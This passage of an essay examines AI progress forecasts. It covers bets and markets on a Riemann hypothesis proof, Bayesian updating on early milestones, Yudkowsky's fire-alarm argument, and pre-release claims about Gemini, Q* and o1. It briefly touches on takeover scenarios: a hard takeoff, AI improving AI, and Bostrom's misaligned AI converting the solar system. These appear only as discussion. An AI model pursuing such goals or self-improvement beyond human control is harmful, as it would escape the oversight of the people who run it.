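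If these were all one forecast, its predicted date moved more than 20 years earlier in twelve months and was still about nine years too late. A long drift in one direction suggests that forecasters were updating too slowly, since anyone who can foresee the next revision should make it now. Another explanation, from Zvi, is that many users don't keep their predictions up to date, so the published date is probably later than the one they would have given if asked again.

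A median alone also doesn't show how likely an early result is. Suppose the median wait for a proof is nine years, and the chance of finding it on any given day stays the same until it is found. The chance that it arrives within one year is then about 7%, and within 40 days about 0.8%. Before the announcement became public, someone asked Claude for the probability of a proof in a 40-day window. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

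Other short-range forecasts look better. According to Understanding AI, superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In February 2026, a play-money market, Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, gave a 25% chance of a proof, and its traders thought humans and AI would most likely find it together. The market had 16 traders, so it is weak evidence of what people in general believed.

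Terence Tao spoke about the problem in mid-October, about ten days after the first entry in Alpöge's timeline. Zvi quotes him as saying that it needs "something beyond current AI… maybe 2050". In Kanjilal's firmer version, nobody could expect a solution before 2050, and then only from people working with a new kind of AI and new mathematics. Both versions put a solution more than 20 years away. Tao had been more cautious earlier in the year. *Human-AI hybrids will dominate math far longer than people think, Tao says*, published by Hvylya, reports that Dwarkesh Patel asked him when AI working alone would produce most mathematical progress. Tao declined to name a year because the necessary breakthroughs would come at random.

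Matt Schwartz made the boldest forecast on 21 December 2024, when he bet Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. The odds were even, and Schwartz won $200 with 41 days to spare. Litt was well informed about AI. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview after the 2025 olympiad, he compared the few open problems that AI had helped to solve with the easier or middling olympiad problems. The comparison was fair at the time, and nothing in it suggested that a Riemann proof would come within the year.

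Zvi thinks Litt made a mistake by not hedging cheaply. If a market had sold claims on a proof at 5 cents on the dollar, for example, Litt could have spent $10 on claims that would pay $200, enough to cover the whole loss.

One win at even odds doesn't show that Schwartz had a better method of forecasting, because thousands of people make predictions about AI and some will be right by luck. The most exact prediction in Zvi's collection comes from a short story that someone posted in July 2026. In the story, the Riemann hypothesis is resolved on 21 November 2026, one day after the real announcement, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem collapses in February 2027.

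The founders of Harmonic, which builds AI for mathematics, also came close. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* reports that they suggested humans and AI might together solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029. They had a commercial reason to be optimistic, but they were less than three years out, and they expected the olympiad result in 2024 or 2025.

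### Forecasts that expected too much

Zvi did not intend his collection to be a fair sample. It includes a list of failed predictions that AI would hit a wall, and that list necessarily leaves out people who predicted too much progress.

*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, though it took 40. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would learn to do any work that a person can do. Open Philanthropy (2016) traces this optimism partly to a belief that all intelligent behaviour rests on a few great principles, which researchers could find in chess and then apply to everything else. Early researchers also thought it would be fairly easy to learn how the human mind works.

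More recent forecasters have also overshot. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a test on which the best models finished the year below the average forecast, although Epoch AI's analyst thought the miss was too small to mean much. Metaculus asks forecasters when one program will count as "weakly general AI" by passing several tests, including a form of the Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game. The median forecast moved later between 2025 and 2026 and was August 2028 by late July. Models improved a great deal over that year, so the delay may be due more to the choice of tests than to slow progress. Companies have little reason to enter a chatbot contest or prepare a model for one old video game.

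Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have its answer published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median forecast was December 2033. By August it was August 2035, and the estimated chance of success before 2030 had fallen from 39% to 27%. A year later OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. If the proof survives peer review and counts as the AI's own work, the 2025 revisions made the forecast less accurate.

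Some low forecasts were right. In early 2025, 75 people answering the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 0.8% chance that this would happen before July of that year, and it didn't.

### How much an early arrival should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how strongly an early arrival supports a real change of method. One multiplies the odds before the event by the ratio of two probabilities:

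new odds = old odds × (chance of an early arrival given a real change ÷ chance of one given steady progress)

Suppose a milestone has a 30% chance of arriving earlier than forecast if a method is a real advance, and a 10% chance of seeming early if AI has only been making steady progress, because the forecasts were poor. An early arrival then triples the odds that the method is a real advance. Someone who started with a 20% belief in a real advance, or odds of 1 to 4, would now have odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

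The result depends heavily on the second figure.

| Chance of an early arrival given steady progress | Odds multiplied by | Belief in a real change, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 43% |
| 15% | 2 | 33% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 25% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 30% | 1 | 20% |

Nobody knows the right figure for AI, but the forecasts give some idea. If forecasters are well calibrated, half of all milestones will arrive before their median dates, so it is no surprise when one does. A second figure of 10% suits an event that good forecasters gave about a 10% chance, as the superforecasters did for another Millennium problem in 2026. But the Metaculus date for the Riemann hypothesis seems to have moved by two decades in a year, which suggests that forecasters had little evidence to work from. If events they call 10% likely happen a quarter of the time, the odds should rise by only a fifth.

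How people learn of a milestone also matters. Suppose they watch ten independent milestones and talk only about those that fall early. The chance that at least one falls early is 65% with steady progress and 97% with a real change. Hearing about one early arrival then multiplies the odds of a real change by 1.5 instead of 3.

Several milestones reached early are stronger evidence than one, though weaker than they seem. Three would multiply the odds by 27 if they were independent, raising a 20% belief to 87%. But if forecasters underestimated AI's progress at the olympiad, they probably underestimated it on the Riemann hypothesis for the same reason. Each surprise should therefore raise both the second figure and the belief in a real change.

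Christiano avoided part of this problem by deciding in advance how much he would update. Before the olympiad result, he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden rise to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. He also wrote that a sudden success in automated proof would be weak evidence about areas with more competition, because few people had worked on automated proof and there was hardly any trend to break.

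Even a large update to a forecast wouldn't identify the cause, because a new training method, a bigger budget and a lucky choice of problem can all make a milestone arrive earlier.

### Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that experts usually can't tell which advances are close. If he is right, milestones will often seem to come early even when progress is steady, so their timing is weak evidence about the methods that reached them.

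The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% did so when two actors beside them stayed calm. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that the others do, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that no event would serve as such an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI). There would be signs that it was coming, but people would always be able to dispute them.

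Yudkowsky gives examples of experts who failed to foresee advances that were only a few years away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is 50 years away or two. He doesn't claim that things always happen soon after someone calls them distant.

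He adds that the date depends on what the best-informed people know, and that most experts are not among them. Later cases fit this well. In January 2016, experts doubted that a Go breakthrough was near, although DeepMind had already made it. Tao gave his 2050 estimate when Alpöge and Claude were probably already at work, and other mathematicians had been reading Masullo's draft for months.

Tools also improve. Yudkowsky suggests that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything that the whole neural network field could barely do five years earlier. Researchers who judge a distant goal by how hard their current work feels will therefore tend to overestimate how long the goal will take to reach.

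His best-known evidence comes from a conference where a panel of famous researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, sentences that test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and within months it had reached about 70%.

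Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of progress. But the researcher's Winograd forecast came true, though only by months. OpenAI's GPT-2 set a record of about 71% in February 2019, and AI didn't pass 80% until later that year.

Computational Complexity (2022) describes a similar case in mathematics. Around 1989, the number theorist Larry Washington predicted that someone would prove Fermat's Last Theorem within ten years, and Andrew Wiles completed his proof within six. When Washington made his prediction, mathematicians already knew that the theorem would follow from another conjecture, so an expert could see a route to a proof. Experts may forecast fairly well when they can see a route and badly when they can't, which would explain why the forecast by Tao, who thought that the Riemann hypothesis needed new mathematics, was so inaccurate.

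Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Those who were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 121 years, while those asked about every task gave 44. He takes this as evidence that people were producing numbers without any basis. Commenters under the essay offered a less damning explanation. The first group had just estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, and may have made each answer later than the one before to stay consistent. Even so, an estimate that changes by 77 years with the order and wording of the questions is not much use.

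Another commenter defended forecasters by comparing breakthroughs to die rolls. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If breakthroughs come at random like this, a forecaster can give a distant date the day before one without having made a mistake. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the date is hard to foresee but weakens his criticism of the people who gave distant dates.

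### Whether the Riemann hypothesis was a warning sign

Some evidence supports Yudkowsky's claim that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. *Scientific American*'s "The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve" quotes Andrew Sutherland, who later checked the proof's files, as saying at a workshop in October 2024 that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet". Two months later, Yudkowsky told his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computers to find a proof, but he was warning about badly chosen goals. His example doesn't imply that any AI that finds a proof is dangerous.

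Even a problem named in advance can be a poor warning sign because, as Yudkowsky noted in 2017, when a machine first does something impressive, the task has often turned out to need less intelligence than people thought. People had named chess in advance too, and Simon's generation expected it to reveal the principles of all intelligent behaviour. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue's win had mostly revealed something about chess, but he read AlphaGo differently because its techniques were more general. By the same reasoning, what the Riemann proof shows about AI in general depends on how Claude found its part of the proof, and Anthropic hasn't explained how it trained the model.

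People disagree widely about what the Riemann proof means. Omni's *AI-chefen* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, took it as a sign that superintelligence is close and said many physicists would consider the atomic bomb simple homework by comparison. But he was comparing how hard the two problems are for people, and different things may be hard for a machine. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as earlier achievements that some people had expected to signal AGI. None produced general agreement that AGI was near, and neither has the Riemann proof, as Yudkowsky had predicted nine years earlier.

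The main reply to him is that mathematical skill may not carry over to other work. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, which is about a separate bet, takes the opposite view and expects no fundamental obstacle to remain once AI can beat humans at mathematics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places the sciences on a scale from deductive to experimental. AI has produced major results in theoretical computer science, which relies on proof as mathematics does. In physics the results are mixed, and an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Even a good theory would need to be confirmed by slow laboratory experiments, which AI can't replace with reasoning.

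This reply is strong against Wang but only partly answers Yudkowsky, whose argument covers only work that one can definitely test. Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but could be enriched further with the same equipment. In his comparison, the further step is AI improving AI, which he thinks a developer can also test.

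His argument therefore depends on how testable AI research is. A computer can immediately measure whether a piece of code runs faster, and Lean can check a proposed step of a proof in seconds. It takes much longer to find out whether a design that helped a small network, as ASI-Arch's did, also improves a large model, because a full training run takes weeks or months.

After the proof, traders bet as if Yudkowsky were at least half right. Within about a week, the market price on someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Zvi considers this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

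## Judging a new model generation before its release

Developers know more about a coming model than outside forecasters do, and they often describe it before anyone else can use it. Since 2023, these descriptions have usually been right about which kind of training would matter, but vague or too optimistic about what it would achieve and when. Researchers can now forecast a model's test scores from the early part of its reinforcement learning, at least on tasks like those it trains on. A result like the Riemann proof is much harder to forecast, because steady gains in reliability can suddenly turn into success.

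### Gemini and Q*

In June 2023 Hassabis told *Wired* about Gemini, the language model Google DeepMind was building to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* quotes him as saying it was "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language skills of large models. According to the article, the techniques are reinforcement learning and tree search, which should give Gemini the ability to solve problems and plan.

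Google launched Gemini that December and stressed in *Introducing Gemini* that the model could work with text, code, audio, images and video together. Google reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on multiple-choice exams and grade-school mathematics, but according to Fortune (2023) it also acknowledged continuing trouble with higher-level reasoning. AlphaGo's techniques should have helped most with that kind of reasoning.

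Hassabis was early rather than wrong. In 2024 AlphaProof used AlphaZero's method to learn from problems that a Gemini model had translated, and in July 2025 Google DeepMind reported that a language model had achieved a gold-medal olympiad score. Someone who took his remark as a forecast about the first Gemini would have waited two years. He was also closer to right about reinforcement learning than about tree search, which has proved hard to combine with language models.

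*OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI researchers had alerted the board to progress on a secret project, Q*, just before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to OODA Loop's account of the report, an unnamed source said that the model, given vast computing resources, could solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, and that this made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify the model's abilities and had not seen the researchers' letter to the board. The Decoder adds that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter.

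OpenAI had already said in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school problems, so the reported ability was not new. If the leak was accurate, the researchers must have been excited about something else, such as how the model had learned or how quickly it improved with more computing. The published details don't show which.

Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, the code name for the work that became o1, so the researchers' optimism looks justified in hindsight. But in November 2023 an outsider could not have told this leak from a false one.

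### o1 and its two curves

OpenAI made much more specific claims when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model ranked in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. OpenAI also reported that o1 placed among the top 500 US students on the AIME, a mathematics exam, and beat experts with doctorates on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in physics, biology and chemistry.

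OpenAI also published two plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME. Accuracy rose with the computing used for reinforcement learning in one plot, and with the computing the model used on each answer in the other. Both plots showed computing on a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, so each further gain of the same size required several times more computing than the last. OpenAI left the numbers off the computing axes, so readers could see that more computing helped but not how much a given gain required.

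The top-500 claim relied heavily on the second kind of computing. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved about 74% of the 2024 AIME, compared with about 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. The claim was based on a score of 93%, which o1 reached when OpenAI collected 1,000 answers to each problem and used a trained scoring program to choose among them, whereas a student gets one attempt. The single-attempt gain was still very large, and it was not due to chance, since DeepSeek reported a similar gain for R1-Zero four months later.

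The wider expectations for o1 are harder to assess. In *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, Sequoia Capital called o1 the most general combination so far of language models and AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning, but admitted that it was better at mathematics than at essays. *o1* (2024), a profile of the model, quotes Noam Brown, who built the poker program Libratus before joining OpenAI. He said the company wanted future versions to think for hours, days or even weeks, and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug, better batteries or "a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis".

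Two years later, a model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work. Brown had identified the right direction, but he gave no date and no test that o1's successors could fail. The proof also came from a rival company's model working with an expert mathematician. Brown's other two examples need laboratory work, which more thinking cannot replace.

### GPT-5 and the models nobody else could use

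Expectations for GPT-5 were higher and less precise. At its launch in August 2025, Altman said that using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Many users were disappointed, and some preferred the older GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT and then restored for paying customers within days. ChatGPT used a program called a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Altman said that the router had failed for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was.

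Users received GPT-5 coolly on launch day, but METR's tests put its time horizon about nine months ahead of the long-run trend. Both assessments make sense, because users were comparing GPT-5 with what they had hoped for, and METR was comparing it with earlier models. OpenAI had also released o1 and its successor o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so attentive users had already seen much of the improvement. Excitement before a launch and a cool reception on the day are therefore both weak evidence of whether a training method is working.

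By 2026, companies were describing results from models they had not released. Anthropic did so in August, when it announced Claude's bound on the zeta zeros. This claim was far easier to check than the Q* leak because anyone could run the proof through Lean without access to the model.

A valid proof shows only that a model succeeded once. Unlike a test score, a list of proofs does not give a success rate unless the company also counts the problems the model failed to solve. The version the company later sells may also differ from the one that produced the results. OpenAI reported AIME scores of about 74% for o1 and about 45% for o1-preview, the early version it released on the day of the announcement.

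### Forecasting scores from the early part of training

If o1's curves had come with numbers, outsiders could have tried to extend them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this with their own models, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They fitted accuracy to an S-shaped curve:

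accuracy = S + (A − S) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

S is the starting accuracy, and A is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited training. C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model starts at 25% accuracy, has a ceiling of 65%, reaches the midpoint between them at 5,000 GPU-hours and has a B of 1. Its accuracy would be 45% at 5,000 GPU-hours, about 61% at 50,000 and about 63% at 100,000.

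In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the rapid early phase, and extended it to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and accuracy levelled off near 65%. Three repeat runs of a smaller experiment suggested an error margin of about two percentage points. A forecast for a larger model, fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000, was also accurate.

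This forecast is impressive, but predicting the effect of doubling the compute can be easy late in training. In the invented example, the second 50,000 GPU-hours add less than two points, so a forecaster who expected no further gain would also have landed within the error margin. The choice of curve matters more. When the researchers fitted a power law, the usual formula for the earlier stage of language-model training, to the same data, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. They justified the S-shaped curve partly by how well it matched this run, so the run was not a completely blind test of that curve.

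The method is most useful for comparing ways of training. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods did better early on but had a lower ceiling. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers or using a larger model also raised it. This limits predictions about the next generation, because a developer will probably change the base model, the answer length and the training method at once. The old curve then no longer applies, and the developer has to start the new training before fitting another.

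Khatri and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 problems they held back from the training collection. These problems were new to the model but of the same kind as the training problems. In some runs with small batches (few problems per training step), accuracy on them kept rising after progress on outside tests had stalled.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts on other kinds of task in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning, and results on individual tests were more erratic than the average across all tests.

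They also compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one that has no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. No one could have told from the early results alone which model was about to slow down.

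Cheng and colleagues also gave a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse, which even a perfect forecast of their mathematics scores would not have revealed.

### What a model's starting point predicts

Some forecasts can be made without reinforcement learning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained twelve versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to play chess. Each version first learned from a different mixture of examples, such as single best moves, longer sequences of good moves or written explanations. Eleven versions then practised four tasks through reinforcement learning: proposing a move, picking the best of five moves, picking the worst of five, and listing a piece's legal moves. The twelfth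 practised only proposing a move.

Three measurements taken before reinforcement learning predicted the average score after it: the model's score on the same tasks, how many of the moves it mentioned while reasoning were legal, and another language model's rating of its reasoning. It is no surprise that a better starting model ends up better. The measurement of legal moves is less subjective than the rating, because a language model only picked the moves out of the reasoning and a chess engine then checked them.

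The predictions concern the four tasks used in training. The researchers also tested the model on checkmate puzzles that were not part of the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lowered the puzzle scores of 8 of the 12 versions, though some drops were tiny. One of the larger runs, built around single best moves, went from 29% to 60% at picking the best of five moves and from 7.0% to 5.3% on the puzzles. The strongest version beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, by 62% to 57% at picking the best move, but lost by 15% to 78% on the puzzles.

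Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, built chess models of up to 1 billion parameters from scratch, training them first on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of early training and reinforcement learning, a model's skill at predicting moves in unseen human games predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more early training also improved faster, and the same pattern appeared in a language model trained on mathematics. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) also reports that a base model's performance predicts how effective reinforcement learning will be.

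Shen and colleagues sorted their puzzles into five levels of difficulty and left the hardest level out of the average scores because their models rarely solved those puzzles. Milestones are usually tasks like these, which current models almost never complete. The training curves and the chess measurements both forecast average scores on tasks like those the models trained on, which is quite different from forecasting a first success on a task that no model can yet do.

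### Why steady improvement can look like a jump

In Shen and colleagues' puzzles, as in a proof, one wrong step anywhere makes the whole solution fail. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each step is 99.9% reliable, the chance rises to about 90%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step more than doubles the success rate.

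The table extends the example. Each row halves the error rate of the row above, so the improvement is steady. The last two columns give the chance that at least one of several attempts at the whole task succeeds.

| Errors per step | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4% | 1.7% | 16% | 82% |
| 2% | 13% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |
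| 0.5% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With one attempt, the first halving raises the model's success rate from almost zero to 1.7%, which hardly anyone would notice. With 100 attempts, the same halving raises it from 2% to 82%. Allowing more attempts therefore makes the milestone arrive earlier and more abruptly.

Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the successful one. Suppose a model makes errors on 4% of the steps in a 100-step task, and its verifier passes every correct solution but also 5% of wrong ones. About three-quarters of the solutions that pass will then be wrong. The proof checker Lean avoids this problem almost entirely, and it can check each step as the model works. If a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can retry each failed step once, its chance of completing the 100-step task rises from 37% to 99%.

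These figures assume that errors are independent. But a model that lacks a crucial idea may fail the same step every time, and neither retries nor better accuracy on other steps will help. Nobody knows beforehand how many steps the solution to an unsolved problem has, or whether the model will always fail one of them. A company could therefore measure its model's reliability precisely and still be unable to predict when the model would produce a famous proof.

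### Five conditions for a fair verdict

A company can't plan a breakthrough like AlphaGo's Move 37, but it could make it possible to judge whether its new training is a real advance. The five conditions below combine lessons from the cases and experiments so far and are not an established standard. The company and its checkers would have to set all five before release and before anyone sees the results.

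- The tasks, and the score on each that would count as success. Otherwise the company can choose the tasks on which its model happened to do well.
- The computing budget, including the number and length of attempts. One attempt and 1,000 attempts gave o1 very different scores on the same exam.
- A comparison model, ideally the same base model without the new training and with the same budget for answering. A rival or an older model differs in too many other ways.
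- Some tasks outside the trained domains. The chess models and the Qwen and Gemma experiments show that gains in training can come with losses elsewhere.
- Independent checkers, with access to the finished model and enough time to test it. They also need to find out whether the tasks, or their solutions, appeared in the training data.

A company could meet these conditions by giving the checkers both versions of the model, without publishing its training method.

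### How o1 measured up in September 2024

OpenAI's announcement of o1 was unusually informative for its time, but it met none of the conditions in full.

| Condition | Available in September 2024 | Not available |
|---|---|---|
| Named tasks | Results on the AIME, Codeforces and GPQA | Public targets set before the results |
| Computing budget | The shape of both curves, and the number of attempts behind some scores | The amount of computing |
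| Comparison model | GPT-4o's scores on the same tests | Scores for o1's own base model |
| Outside tasks | ARC Prize's puzzles, tried on o1-preview | The same test on the full o1 |
| Independent checkers | Tests by METR and Apollo Research, and public access to o1-preview | Public access to the full o1 |

The weakest part of the case for o1 was the comparison with GPT-4o. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI compared GPT-4o with o1-preview and with o1, which was "not out yet". If o1 also had a better base model or better data, some of its lead came from those rather than from reasoning training.

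Outsiders began filling in the other gaps at once. ARC Prize ran o1 on its abstract puzzles with the same software it had used for earlier models, and the scores were modest compared with o1's impressive results in mathematics and programming. On the day of the announcement, van Doorn, Topaz and Rute discussed the results on a forum for Lean users, in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024). Rute thought the approach was very similar to what already worked for formal proof, and wanted to see the model tested on formal proofs.

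METR had access to OpenAI's o1 models before their release, but not enough to reach a firm conclusion. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *OpenAI o1*, quotes METR's finding that it "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities of the models" in the time it had. This means that METR could not rule out that the models would do better with more effort from the testers, not that the models had shown extraordinary ability.

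In September 2024, a careful reader could have concluded that OpenAI had greatly improved its models' performance on problems with checkable answers, and that more compute would probably improve it further. It was still unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning training, or whether it would help with other work.

DeepSeek supplied the missing comparison in January 2025, when it reported R1-Zero's scores on the same exam before and after reinforcement learning on a known base model. According to Khatri and colleagues, that reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing used for the base model. DeepSeek also released the model, so others could repeat the tests.
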